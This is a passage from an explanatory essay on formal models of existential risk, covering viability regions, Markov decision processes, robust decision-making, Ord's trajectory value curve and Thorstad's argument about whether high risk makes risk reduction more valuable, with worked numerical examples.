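where h₁ is the rate at which people harvest it. Type 2 follows the same equation with the labels swapped, except that it grows twice as fast before harvesting. The land is in a desirable state if plants cover more than 65% of it.

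The normal harvest rate is 0.2 for both types. If only type 1 is present, its cover stops changing when √x₁ − x₁ = 0.2. The stable solution is 52% cover, which is too low to be desirable. Type 2 alone settles at 79%. Land dominated by type 2 is therefore in a shelter, since it remains desirable without harvest restrictions.

Suppose that type 1 dominates. A quota that halves the harvest rate raises its cover from 52% to 79%, and the land stays desirable for as long as the quota lasts. People could instead stop harvesting type 2 and harvest type 1 at twice the normal rate until type 2 takes over, then lift every restriction for good. But during the change the soil suits neither type and total cover falls below 65%, so the land under the quota is in a lake.

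Heitzig and colleagues describe a *lake dilemma*, a choice between uninterrupted good conditions that depend on constant management and a bad period followed by safety. They think humanity could face it if a move to a carbon-free economy temporarily made poorer countries worse off. In a *glade dilemma*, an unsafe place is more attractive than the shelter next to it.

The equations imply that a lake and a backwater can look almost identical. If type 2 has died out, protecting it achieves nothing. The quota still keeps type 1 at 79%, but people can no longer reach the shelter and must keep the quota forever. Someone who measured only the total cover could not tell this patch from one with a few type 2 plants left.

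The paper's examples have only two variables each, so the regions can be drawn on a page. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* redefines the main regions so that a standard algorithm can calculate them. Even with a better algorithm, however, someone would still have to choose which variables and options to include.

### Adding probabilities

In the plant model, a management option always does what people expect. A *Markov decision process*, the standard model of repeated choice under uncertainty, drops this assumption. It is like Arepo's chain of civilisations with choices added, and it consists of:

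- the possible states;
- the actions available in each state;
- the transition probabilities, meaning the chance of each next state given the present state and the action taken;
- the rewards, which say how good each step is.

A policy for such a process can give a probability for each action instead of specifying a single action. The best policy is usually the one with the highest expected total reward.

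A policy is a rule for choosing actions depending on what happens, whereas a plan is a fixed list of actions. Botta and colleagues give the example of a driver told to turn left, turn right, stop for ten seconds at the traffic light and turn right again. Following this plan is liable to cause an accident, because the instructions don't change with what the driver meets on the way. They therefore argue that advisers should offer governments policies rather than plans.

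*A Thought Experiment on Sustainable Management of the Earth System* (Heitzig, Barfuss and Donges, 2018) turns the lake dilemma into a process with four states and two choices. A small tribe lives on the fruit of the last tree on an island. Any generation could build a boat from the tree and sail to a rich, empty land. The voyage would take a whole generation, who would suffer deeply and never see the new land, but their descendants would be safe forever. If a generation stays, the tree survives with probability η; otherwise a storm destroys it and the tribe has to live on grass for good.

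If nobody ever leaves, the tribe is certain to lose the tree eventually, and if the first generation leaves, safety is certain. Now suppose that each generation stays with probability x. The chance that the tribe ever reaches the new land is then

(1 − x) / (1 − xη).

If the tree has a 99% chance of surviving each generation and every generation has a 90% chance of staying, the tribe has a 92% chance of reaching safety. If every generation has a 99% chance of staying, the tribe's chance is only 50%, even though the first generation has the same options in both cases.

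### The best policy and the forecast

A single choice is enough to separate what humanity could achieve from what it probably will achieve. Suppose that humanity can develop a dangerous technology cautiously, with a 90% chance of success, or hastily, with a 50% chance. Given what we know about politics, we expect it to choose caution with probability 25%. The best policy is to be cautious, which gives a 90% chance of success. The forecast is

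0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6.

The next table gives the effect of several possible changes on both figures.

| Change | Best policy | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% |
| The cautious option disappears | 50% | 50% |
| The chance of choosing caution falls to 5% | 90% | 52% |
| The chance of choosing caution rises to 50% | 90% | 70% |
| The hasty option becomes 60% likely to succeed | 90% | 67.5% |

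Losing the cautious option lowers the first measure by 40 percentage points but the second, the forecast, by only 10, because humanity probably wasn't going to use that option. Making caution less likely lowers only the forecast. So when someone says that an event has badly damaged humanity's prospects, we need to know which measure they mean. Greaves compared these and other readings of "potential" and preferred the one that corresponds to the forecast.

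*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) makes the same distinction for automated systems. It defines the probability of reaching a set of target states under a given policy, and the maximum and minimum of that probability over all policies. In the example, the probability is 60% under the given policy, the maximum is 90% and the minimum is 50%.

Expected-value calculations should use the forecast, since an option adds no expected value if nobody will take it. But the figure under the best policy is still worth calculating, because the gap between it and the forecast is the most that better decisions could gain. Here the gap is 30 points, so persuading people to be cautious could gain a lot. If the cautious option were only 52% likely to succeed, even perfect persuasion would gain less than 2 points, and researchers would do better to look for a new option.

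Which policy is best also depends on which ones we consider. Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems*, study how to maximise the chance of reaching a goal while avoiding certain states. They show that a policy that always responds to a state in the same way can do far worse than one whose response changes over time.

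### When nobody agrees on the probabilities

A Markov decision process needs a probability for every transition. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, offer a method for problems where there may be no agreed figures. They call this *deep uncertainty*: analysts don't know, or the parties to a decision can't agree on, how the system works, how probable the various possibilities are, or how to value the outcomes. They organise such a problem under four letters, known as XLRM:

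- X, the exogenous uncertainties, are factors that matter but that the decision-makers don't control.
- L, the policy levers, are the near-term actions available to them.
- R, the relationships, describe how the future follows from the uncertainties and the levers.
- M, the measures, are the standards for ranking the results.

A computer then tests each strategy in hundreds to millions of possible futures. The aim is to find a *robust* strategy, one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures and value systems. Analysts compare strategies by their *regret*, which is how far a strategy falls short of the best one available in the same future.

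Lempert and his co-authors use economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century as their demonstration. At first, the only policy available is a pollution tax that speeds up cleaner innovation. No fixed strategy was robust, so they added near-term emissions milestones, and then the ability to relax them. They say that robust strategies are often adaptive in this way.

To illustrate the method, suppose one country is choosing between caution and haste, and people disagree about whether its rivals would also hold back or would race ahead. The table gives the country's chance of success in each case, using invented figures.

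| Strategy | Rivals hold back | Rivals race ahead | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 90% | 30% | 20 points |
| Hasty | 50% | 50% | 40 points |
| Cautious, but speeding up if rivals race | 85% | 45% | 5 points |

Whether or not there is a race, the third strategy is close to the best but never the best itself. It has the highest expected chance of success for anyone who puts the probability of a race between 25% and 87.5%, so two advisers who put it at 30% and 80% could agree on what to do without settling their disagreement. An adviser who put it at 10% would still prefer plain caution, and the regret figures are no reason to think this adviser is wrong.

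Without probabilities, a strategy's largest regret may come from a future that almost nobody believes in. Someone could discredit the third strategy just by adding a far-fetched future in which it failed badly. People therefore have to decide which futures are plausible enough to include, which brings back some of the disagreement about probabilities. Lempert and colleagues accept that their method can't prove one strategy better than another in all possible futures. They claim only that it can produce persuasive arguments from a large, well-chosen sample of futures.

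### Humanity is not one decision-maker

These models are easiest to apply when one decision-maker is in control, such as a farmer setting a quota or a driver turning the wheel. No one has that kind of control over humanity. Schellnhuber, whose work inspired the picture of the boat, lists symbols for a "Global Subject" and its "Pool of Control Options" in *Earth System Analysis*. Botta and colleagues note that control theory traditionally takes the point of view of an individual decision-maker and leaves competition between several to game theory. The demonstration by Lempert and colleagues also leaves out how one region's policy might affect another's choices.

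The 25% chance of caution could result from several decisions. Suppose the cautious option requires two rival countries to choose it, and each does so independently with probability 50%. If one country commits to caution, the forecast rises from 60% to 70%. Humanity could achieve 90% if both countries committed.

Even the 70% forecast depends on the second country not reacting. If the commitment reassures the second country and raises its chance of being cautious to 80%, the forecast is 82%. If the second country sees an opportunity to get ahead and its chance of being cautious falls to 20%, the forecast is 58%, which is worse than if the first country had made no commitment. In a model with one decision-maker, caution would be the best choice either way, but such a model would leave out how the second country will react, which matters most to the first country.

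Later generations are separate decision-makers. In their island thought experiment, Heitzig and colleagues first treat humanity as a single agent that lives forever. They then treat each generation as a new agent that can recommend or anticipate later generations' choices but can't make them. Similarly, Lempert and colleagues classify the information, values and capabilities of future decision-makers as uncertainties (X) rather than levers (L), though they add that people today may still influence those values.

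This division is useful for existential-risk strategies because the same choice can be a lever for one person and an uncertainty for another. Humanity's choice between caution and haste is a lever in the 90% figure and an uncertainty in the 60% figure. For a foundation, that choice is an uncertainty and its own grants are the levers. Suppose it can fund either safety work that raises the cautious option's chance of success from 90% to 98%, or a campaign that raises the chance of humanity choosing caution from 25% to 35%. The safety work adds 8 points to the chance of success under the best policy but only 2 to the forecast. The campaign adds nothing under the best policy but 4 points to the forecast, so the foundation should fund the campaign. A planner who controlled humanity's choice would fund the safety work instead.

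### Unknown actions

Which states people can reach depends on their options, and nobody has a full list of humanity's options over the coming centuries. In the plant example, the land under the quota is in a lake only because people can protect type 2. Without that option it would be in a backwater, although the plants and the soil would be the same. A new invention could turn a backwater into a lake, and the discovery that a planned rescue doesn't work could turn a glade into an abyss.

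Lempert and colleagues say their "greatly truncated menu of policy levers" is the main reason their demonstration can't support actual policy conclusions. The problem is worse for claims about permanent loss. The claim that nobody could ever overthrow a world dictatorship implies that no action would work, including actions nobody has thought of. Giving the regime a small chance of falling, as Greaves does, is more cautious than placing it in a trench, where no action could end it.

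We also have to decide which actions count as management, because this can affect whether existential security is a shelter. Shovelain and Kristoffersson's good future is safe because a wise and coordinated society protects it. The society is in a shelter if that protection is part of how it normally works, but may be in a backwater if the protection counts as management. Heitzig and colleagues give the example of a "machine world" in which humanity controls nature down to the smallest detail and can never stop.

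Even a shelter is only guaranteed to withstand small disturbances. A peaceful world with no defence against asteroids could count as a shelter if the model left asteroids out, though few people would call it secure.

### Specifying "desirable"

The boundary of the desirable region can matter as much as the facts about the system. If the plant example required only 45% cover instead of 65%, type 1 would be acceptable without a quota because it settles at 52%, and the lake around it would become a second shelter.

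For the real world, Heitzig and colleagues suggest using human rights and the United Nations' development goals as the standard, or keeping the Earth close to the conditions of the past 12,000 years or so, in which civilisation developed. *Conceptualizing World-Earth System resilience* (2022) describes a way to combine the two, in which environmental limits set a maximum for how much people can disturb the Earth and social needs set a minimum for what they must take from it. Heitzig and colleagues note that the Earth is already in the dark by the environmental standard, because humanity has probably crossed the limits for climate change and biosphere health. Someone who worried only about extinction would say it is still in the sun.

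Assigning rewards to outcomes is even harder than drawing one boundary. Botta and colleagues consider this a more serious obstacle to their approach than uncertainty about how the system behaves. They suggest giving a reward of zero to states that everyone wants to avoid and one to all others. Lempert and colleagues instead rank each future by four measures, which cover either rich countries or the whole world, with or without the environment. A strategy that does well on all four should appeal to people with different priorities.

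The classification becomes simpler if the only states we want to avoid are extinction and others that the world can never leave. The world can't pass through any of these states on the way to safety, so there are no lakes. There are no eddies either, which leaves shelters, glades, backwaters, abysses and trenches.

The islanders have no dilemma by this standard, because the unpleasant voyage leads to permanent safety, while staying eventually leads to permanent ruin. Their choice is difficult only if the suffering of one generation also counts as something to avoid. Heitzig and colleagues analysed the choice using several theories of welfare and responsibility and found wide disagreement. Concern for the long-term future tends to favour the voyage, while concern for equality between generations tends to favour staying.

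## Measuring a whole trajectory: what "speeding up progress" can mean

The islanders have to weigh one miserable generation against a long, safe future. To do that, they need a measure of how good a whole trajectory is, as well as transition probabilities. The same measure would help us assess the claim that we should speed up progress, because arriving somewhere sooner might not make the future better overall.

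### Speeding up and changing course

In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013) pictures the world's trajectory as a collection of graphs showing how people's wealth, happiness, technology and so on change over time. He distinguishes three ways to do good. An action can have *proximate benefits*, such as giving a blind child her sight. It can speed up development, so that the world moves along the same trajectory faster. Or it can cause a *trajectory change*, which alters the trajectory itself.

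Edison's light bulb sped up development, since somebody else would have invented one later. The US Constitution changed the trajectory, because its framers could easily have written a different document and it is now hard to amend. Preventing an existential catastrophe is an extreme trajectory change, but teaching the next generation slightly better values might be a small one. Beckstead therefore thinks maxipok is too narrow. Preventing a catastrophe is better than improving the future by a millionth, but the small improvement may be much easier to achieve.

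Later writers use Beckstead's term "trajectory change" differently. The forum post *Past and future trajectory changes* excludes anything that works by preventing existential catastrophe. The EA Forum wiki entry *Trajectory change* defines it as "a persistent change to total value at every point in the long-term future". If life is steadily improving, a permanent one-year head start raises value at every later date until the trajectory ends, so it would be a trajectory change by the wiki's definition, although Beckstead would call it speeding up.

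Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, classify the trajectories rather than the changes. They describe four types:

- *status quo* trajectories, in which civilisation stays broadly as it is;
- *catastrophe* trajectories, in which one or more events do it significant harm;
- *technological transformation* trajectories, in which radical breakthroughs put it on a different course;
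- *astronomical* trajectories, in which it expands beyond the Earth.

These types overlap, since a breakthrough could lead to a catastrophe or to expansion into space. Baum and his co-authors also admit that "status quo" is fuzzy. It could mean that civilisation stays the same or that its present trends continue, which over a few centuries could produce a very different world.

They sketch each type as a curve but leave the vertical axis unlabelled, because what to plot depends on one's ethical theory. Somebody who cares about average wellbeing has little interest in population size, while somebody who prioritises the worst off needs to know about inequality. Leaving the axis unlabelled keeps the classification neutral, but it also prevents anyone from using the curves to calculate how much better one trajectory is than another.

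### Ord's value curve

Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a chapter of the 2025 book *Essays on Longtermism*, puts value itself on the vertical axis. The height of his curve is the value of humanity at each moment. For a classical utilitarian, that would be all the happiness at that moment minus all the suffering. The area under the curve is the total value of the future. He uses the following symbols:

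- v(t) is the value at time t, in units per year, with t = 0 now.
- τ (tau) is the time at which humanity's future ends.
- v₀ and v_τ are the values now and at the end.
- v̄ is the average value between now and the end.
- V is the total value of the future, which equals v̄ × τ.

Economists usually give less weight to later benefits, partly because a dollar is worth less to the richer people of the future. This reason doesn't apply to a curve that already measures value instead of money. Ord also rejects discounting value merely because it comes later, since he thinks people matter equally whenever they live. He considers only futures that end eventually, so the area under the curve is finite.

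Nobody knows the shape of the curve, so Ord looks for simple changes whose effects depend on only a few of its features, and he finds four.

| Change | What happens to the curve | Effect on total value |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement of a years | It moves left by a years | (v_τ − v₀) × a if the end date stays fixed; −v₀ × a if the end also comes a years sooner |
| Speed-up by a factor g | It shrinks horizontally | (v_τ − v̄) × (1 − 1/g) × τ if the end date stays fixed; −v̄ × (1 − 1/g) × τ if the end comes sooner by the same factor |
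| Gain of b | It rises by b everywhere | b × τ |
| Enhancement by a factor g | It rises in the same proportion everywhere | (g − 1) × v̄ × τ |

The two advancement formulas and the first speed-up formula are approximations for small changes. In an advancement, the world skips the next a years, which are worth about v₀ × a. If the end date stays fixed, the world also gets an extra a years of development at the end, worth about v_τ × a. Everything in between is the same, only earlier. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion, unless a longer future also has a higher value per year at its end. If the final years are no better than the present, the advancement has no benefit.

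A speed-up puts humanity further ahead as time passes. Humanity might do in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. If the end date stays fixed, this is good only if the final level of value is above the trajectory's average, and the benefit grows with the length of the future. The agricultural and industrial revolutions look like large speed-ups. But if other people would have started farming later anyway, the first farmers produced only an advancement. Ord thinks this is probably true of farming, which began independently in at least five parts of the world. He is less sure about the industrial revolution.

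Gains and enhancements face the same difficulty. A scientific discovery isn't a permanent gain if somebody else would have made it later. Saving a species or a work of art from destruction is a better example, at least for people who think its value is proportional to how long it lasts. The value of a gain grows with the length of the future but not with its height, so a gain becomes relatively unimportant if the future is very good. The value of an enhancement grows with both. For example, if humanity's values are going to be locked in, improving them beforehand could make every later century better by the same proportion.

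### A century on a straight line

Suppose value starts at zero and rises by one unit a year for 100 years, after which humanity ends. Then v(t) = t, and the total value is the area of a triangle, 100 × 100 / 2 = 5,000. The next table shows the effect of several changes.

| Change | Total value |
|---|---|
| None | 5,000 |
| Everything happens a year earlier, and the end date stays fixed | 5,100 |
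| Everything happens a year earlier, including the end | 4,999.5 |
| Humanity survives for one more year | 5,100.5 |
| 1% speed-up, and the end date stays fixed | 5,050 |
| 1% speed-up, and the end comes sooner by the same factor | 4,950.5 |
| Gain of 1 | 5,100 |
| 1% enhancement | 5,050 |

Whether accelerating progress is good therefore depends on an assumption about the end date, which people who call it good rarely mention. The third row is slightly worse than the first because humanity loses the first year, worth 0.5, and gets nothing in return. The second row is better because humanity loses that year but reaches a 101st year of development, worth 100.5. An extra year of survival also adds the 101st year, without skipping the first.

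The table also shows that one change can belong to two of Ord's types. A one-year advancement and a gain of 1 both turn the line t into t + 1, and a 1% speed-up and a 1% enhancement both turn it into 1.01t. The two changes in each pair differ only if the end date moves or the curve has a different shape. Ord points out that on an exponential curve, an advancement acts like an enhancement. Someone who observed only that life had become better than expected couldn't always tell which type of change had caused it.

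Ord's approximation puts the loss in the third row at zero, because v₀ is zero, but the true loss is 0.5. The approximation is good only if value changes little during the years that the world skips. If value changed by less than 5% a year, the approximation would be accurate to within 5% for advancements of up to a year.

### Does progress bring the end closer?

Ord examines the assumption about the end date in a separate 2024 essay, *On the Value of Advancing Progress*. He argues that a fixed end date is plausible if humanity lasts until the Sun burns out, or if an asteroid or a supervolcano destroys it, but that faster progress probably brings the end sooner if the cause is nuclear war, early exhaustion of resources or a build-up of bureaucracy and decadence. He doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely, and he stresses that he isn't arguing against progress. He objects that advocates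 of progress have studied how much it has improved people's lives but not whether it shortens humanity's future.

He suspects that people missed the problem because economic models often assume that progress continues forever. A curve with no end can be shifted earlier without ever running out. He finds this uncomfortably similar to a Ponzi scheme, since each year's benefits are borrowed from the next year and never have to be repaid.

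We can still estimate an advancement's expected value when we don't know whether it would move the end date. In the straight-line example, an advancement adds 100 if the date is fixed and loses 0.5 if it moves, so its expected value is positive if the chance that the date is fixed is more than about 0.5%. In a similar calculation by Ord, where the final years are ten times as good as the present, that chance has to be more than 10%. He considers this a promising way to defend progress.

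But progress looks better in this example because the straight line starts at zero. If value is already 50 and will rise steadily to 100 over the century, the chance has to be more than 50%. And if civilisation declines before it ends, so that humanity's last years are worse than today, a permanent advancement does harm even with a fixed end date. A temporary advancement could still help. If the world in the original example keeps its one-year lead until year 60 and then returns to its old path, the benefit is about 60, and the end date doesn't matter because the lead has gone by then.

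Progress might also let humanity skip some danger. Suppose the original example has a 2% chance of extinction at the end of the first year. Without an advancement, the expected value is 0.5 + 0.98 × 4,999.5, or about 4,900. If this is a state risk, which builds up with time, an advancement avoids it, and the expected value rises to 4,999.5 even though the end comes a year sooner. If it is a step risk from a new technology, the advancement only brings it forward, and the expected value falls slightly to 4,899.5.

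Defenders of progress have taken up this possibility. When someone on a progress-studies forum asked for *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, the person who answered recommended Aschenbrenner's work on growth and existential risk. Another reply, *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, accepts that the case for speeding up progress becomes "much murkier" without a discount on the future.

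Ord would welcome a successful argument of this kind, but he points out that it differs from the original argument, which was that progress makes life better, not that it makes humanity last longer. He also doubts that progress can do much about natural risks, since the fossil record suggests they add up to less than 1 in 1,000 per century, whereas progress seems to have created larger risks.

Advancing only the safer kinds of progress avoids much of the problem. But Ord notes that if advancing everything would be bad and advancing some parts would be good, then advancing the rest is probably worse than advancing everything. The rest might include much of science, technology and economic growth, which advocates of progress usually want more of.

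### Progress compared with survival

Ord also compares these changes with reducing existential risk. For simplicity, he assumes that the risk comes at the start and that a catastrophe would make the future worthless. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% then multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, an increase of 1.25%. Reducing risk therefore works like an enhancement, and its value grows with both the length and the height of the future.

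For example, value might rise steadily from 0 to 100 over 100 years in one future and over 10,000 years in another. In each case, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving to enjoy that future.

| Change | Added expected value, 100 years | Added expected value, 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| One-year advancement with a fixed end date | 80 | 80 |
| One more percentage point of survival | 50 | 5,000 |

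The advancement is better in the short future and far worse in the long one. For a future of a million years spent mostly on a high plateau, Ord calculates that a one-year advancement is about as valuable as improving the chance of survival by one part in a million. He thinks improving survival by that much is much easier, because advancing all of progress by a year might take as much effort as everyone alive could make in a year.

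Beckstead had reached a similar conclusion by estimating that humanity has at least 10 billion expected years ahead. Reducing existential risk by one in a million is then worth 10,000 years, while we could speed up development by a few decades at best. But he noticed that the indirect effects of faster development could matter more. Suppose this century has a 1% chance of a war between major nuclear powers, such a war has a 1% chance of becoming a major nuclear war, and a major nuclear war has a 1% chance of causing extinction. If faster development gets us through the century in 99 years and so lowers the chance of war by a hundredth of its value, it reduces the risk of extinction by one in 100 million and adds 100 expected years. He was open to a rival calculation that gave minus 100 years, but thought the effects were unlikely to cancel out.

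An enhancement could compete with risk reduction if it were truly permanent. In another chapter of the same book, Alexandrie and Eden (2025) argue that extinction risk mitigation is not uniquely cost-effective in standard population models. Ord's formulas allow for the same conclusion. If total wellbeing is what matters, permanently increasing the population by 1% without making anyone worse off is an enhancement, and is worth as much as improving the chance of survival by 1%. Whether the increase would last is a harder question. Ord thinks risk reduction has an advantage here, because existential catastrophes are by definition irreversible, or nearly so.

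### Length and average value

When Ord posted the chapter on the EA Forum, William MacAskill replied with a comment headed *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*. He observed that V = v̄ × τ suggests improving the future either by making it longer or by raising its average value. He wanted to keep these separate because the term "existential risk" blurs them. For example, Ord had equated a 20% existential risk with an 80% chance of survival, although humanity can survive some existential catastrophes.

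Whether it matters more to raise the future's average value or to extend its length depends on other beliefs. Raising the average matters more if the future will probably be worthless or bad, or if another civilisation would make equally good use of our resources after our extinction. Extending the length matters more if nearly every civilisation that survives will reach the same low ceiling of value or come to hold the right moral views. MacAskill also thought that length is nearly binary, since humanity will probably either die out within a thousand years or last for billions. The average could be anywhere between the best possible and the worst, so he saw less reason to concentrate on drastic changes to it.

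Ord answered that he had meant an 80% chance of surviving with our potential intact. He agreed that the two factors are useful, but he thinks of risk reduction as making the future less likely to stop now or later, not simply as lengthening it. In unpublished extensions of the model, he adds a second curve for the probability that humanity survives to each date, and reducing risk raises this curve.

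The timing of a risk would then affect the result. If the straight-line future has a 20% chance of ending immediately, its expected value is 4,000. If the same risk comes in year 50 instead, humanity is certain to get the first 1,250 units and has an 80% chance of getting the other 3,750, so the expected value is 4,250. The published model can't represent this difference because it uses a single end date.

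Another commenter asked why the curve covers only humanity. Ord wants to count animals too, and considered letting the curve represent humanity's effects on all beings. But that curve might not fall to zero when humans die out, since our past actions could go on helping or harming other species. He prefers to set the curve to zero at extinction, because humanity no longer flourishes or makes choices after that, and because the simpler curve is easier to analyse. He would use it only if it led to the same recommendations as the broader one.

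Suppose two policies give humanity the same history and the same end date, but one leaves a thriving natural world and the other a dead planet. Ord's curve gives them equal value, but anyone who cares about animals should prefer the first. Dystopias raise a different problem. Treating a dystopia as worth nothing is a reasonable approximation if life there has little value, but Ord acknowledged that the approximation fails if the future is vastly worse than nothing.

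### Can value at each moment be added up?

Ord states that the area under the curve is meaningful only if value is at least roughly a quantity and the value of the whole trajectory is the sum of its values at different times. Several theories besides total utilitarianism fit these conditions, including some that count inequality at each moment as bad.

Beckstead relies on a similar condition, Period Independence, under which the value a period adds to history doesn't depend on what happens in other periods. To support it, he imagines that world leaders decide to build a defence against asteroids for the sake of future generations. They then learn that life on Earth was planted by people in an unreachable region of spacetime, many of whom had wonderful lives. The leaders conclude that the defence is less important because the universe has already contained so much value. Their conclusion seems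 absurd, which is a good reason to reject theories in which extra lives matter less because there have already been many.

This argument is less convincing against people who care about the shape of history. Some philosophers think that a life that gets better is preferable to one that gets worse, even if both contain the same total wellbeing. Somebody might likewise prefer a century of human history that rises from 0 to 100 over one that falls from 100 to 0, although both have an area of 5,000. Beckstead replies that such views would also make the importance of the asteroid defence depend on the distant past. Someone with such a view could avoid this by caring only about the shape of human history. Beckstead also replies, more practically, that humanity will probably improve if it survives, so people who want history to improve have a reason to prevent extinction.

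Ord's conditions also exclude the view that we should maximise the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, and this view can reverse his result. Suppose the population is constant, and count only people who live from now on. If everything in the straight-line example happens a year earlier, including the end, total value falls from 5,000 to 4,999.5. But the average over the years that humanity exists rises from 50 to 50.5, because the skipped year is the worst one. Someone who cared only about this average would welcome the advancement.

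People who accept both conditions must still agree on which level of value counts as zero. This choice matters only when the end date moves, because with a fixed end date the benefit of an advancement depends on the difference in value between the final years and the present. If every point on the straight line is one unit lower, the first year is worth −0.5, and skipping it raises the total from 4,900 to 4,900.5. Baum and colleagues suggest that the value of the present world may be negative once we count farm animals, since people slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food in 2012, many of which had suffered in factory farms. Anyone who counts those animals and agrees that the curve is now below zero should favour an advancement even if it brings the end of humanity forward by the same amount.

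## Does high risk make risk reduction more valuable?

When Ord compared progress with survival, he assumed for simplicity that all the existential risk comes at the start. If risk returns every century, a popular argument becomes much weaker. The argument is that reducing existential risk is enormously valuable because the risk is very high. This sounds like common sense, because people usually have more reason to act against a probable threat than an improbable one.

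The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that high risk often makes risk reduction less valuable. He accepts for the sake of argument that we should maximise expected value and that total wellbeing is what matters, so his opponents can't attribute the disagreement to different ethics. He argues against the "astronomical value thesis", the claim that the best available ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomical value.

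### The Simple Model

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an earlier version of the paper, credits the basic model to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century of human existence is worth v and carries the same risk r of catastrophe. Every catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value happens afterwards. A century counts only if humanity survives it, which makes the expected value of the future

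v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4v. With a risk of 1%, it is worth 99v.

Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves all later risk unchanged. We can work out the value of this reduction in three steps.

1. If humanity survives this century, it gets the century itself, worth v, and then faces the same prospects as before, worth v(1 − r)/r. These add up to v/r.
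2. The action raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r.
3. The action is therefore worth f × r × v/r, which is f × v.

The risk r cancels out. Halving a 20% risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and survival is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.5v. Halving a 1% risk raises the chance by only half a point, but survival is worth 100v, so the gain is again 0.5v. A higher risk leaves more risk to remove, but it also shortens the future we can expect to protect. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only v.

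Comparing equal fractions may seem unfair, since cutting a risk from 20% to 10% could be harder than cutting it from 2% to 1%. But if we compare percentage points instead, risk reduction looks less valuable when risk is high. Removing one point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% and v when it is 1%. The model doesn't include costs, though. If removing a point at 20% risk cost one-twentieth as much as at 1%, the two would be equally good investments. So the model shows that high risk alone doesn't make risk reduction more valuable, but it doesn't show that pessimists should care less about reducing risk.

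A century is also worth a great deal. Eight billion people living for a hundred years have 800 billion years of life between them, so a relative cut of 0.01% in this century's risk is worth 80 million years of life. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, takes about $100 per year of life saved as a benchmark for the best global health work. By that standard, the cut would justify spending up to $8 billion. A relative cut of one part in a trillion would be worth less than one year of life. In the Simple Model, whether risk reduction is a better use of money than other good causes depends on its cost, and it might still be.

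### The time of perils

Many people who think existential risk is high also think it won't stay high. The *time of perils* hypothesis, a name that comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that humanity is living through an unusually dangerous period and that risk will drop to a low level if we survive it.

Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v/0.001, or 1,000v. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, as before, so it is worth 100v. That is 200 times as much as in the Simple Model, although the action and this century's risk are the same.

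The common-sense argument works under this assumption. If this century's risk were only 1%, halving it would be worth 5v, so higher risk now makes risk reduction more valuable. But the argument depends on a premise about all later centuries, which people who say "risk is very high, so reducing it is enormously valuable" rarely state.

People often bring in the missing premise through the phrase "existential security". Assuming that humanity will reach existential security once it gets through the present dangers already assumes that the later risk is low. The map with two futures included the same assumption by treating lasting safety as an absorbing state. In Thorstad's formula, the later risk is a separate number, and the result is very sensitive to it. Halving this century's 20% risk is worth 10v if the later risk is 1%, and 1,000v if it is 0.01%.

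The value also depends on what "stays low" means. Suppose the Earth remains habitable for another ten million centuries. If later risk is a constant 0.1% per century, halving this century's risk is still worth about 100v. If later risk starts at 1% and shrinks by a tenth every century, as in the earlier example, halving this century's risk is worth about 900,000v. Both futures fit Ord's description of existential security, but the same action is 9,000 times as valuable in the second.

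Security also has to arrive soon. If the perilous period lasts N centuries and the later risk is r_l, reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − r_l)/r_l.

The first term is the gain during the perilous period and is always less than v. The second is the gain from being more likely to reach safety. The table shows what halving this century's risk is worth if the risk is 20% in every perilous century.

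| Perilous centuries | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10v | 100v | 1,000v |
| 2 | 8.1v | 80v | 800v |
| 5 | 4.4v | 41v | 410v |
| 10 | 1.8v | 14v | 135v |
| 20 | 0.6v | 1.9v | 15v |
| 50 | 0.5v | 0.5v | 0.5v |

*High risk, low reward* gives corresponding figures for a 10% reduction, which are a fifth as large. Its text gives the value of this reduction as 160 centuries if there are two perilous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, but its formula and table give 16.

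Thorstad compares a short perilous period to a weekend when you have a 20% chance of dying each day. If you survive, you can expect a long and happy life, so it makes sense to spend a lot on protection. If the danger instead lasts all year, you will almost certainly die whatever you do this weekend, so you might as well enjoy the time you have.

The second term of the formula is largest when the risk per century is 1/N. With ten perilous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, halving this century's risk is worth 4.6v if the risk is 1% per century, 20v if it is 10% and 14v if it is 20%. So in this example, higher risk makes risk reduction more valuable until the risk reaches about 10% per century, and less valuable after that.

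### Growth, permanent reductions and background risk

The Simple Model assumes that every century is equally good. If later centuries are better, perhaps because more people are alive, survival is worth more. The next table shows the value of halving this century's risk when the Nth century is worth v, N × v, N² × v or N³ × v, with the same risk in every century.

| Growth in value | Risk 20% | Risk 1% |
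|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5v | 0.5v |
| Linear | 2.5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 22.5v | 9,950v |
| Cubic | 302.5v | about 3 million v |

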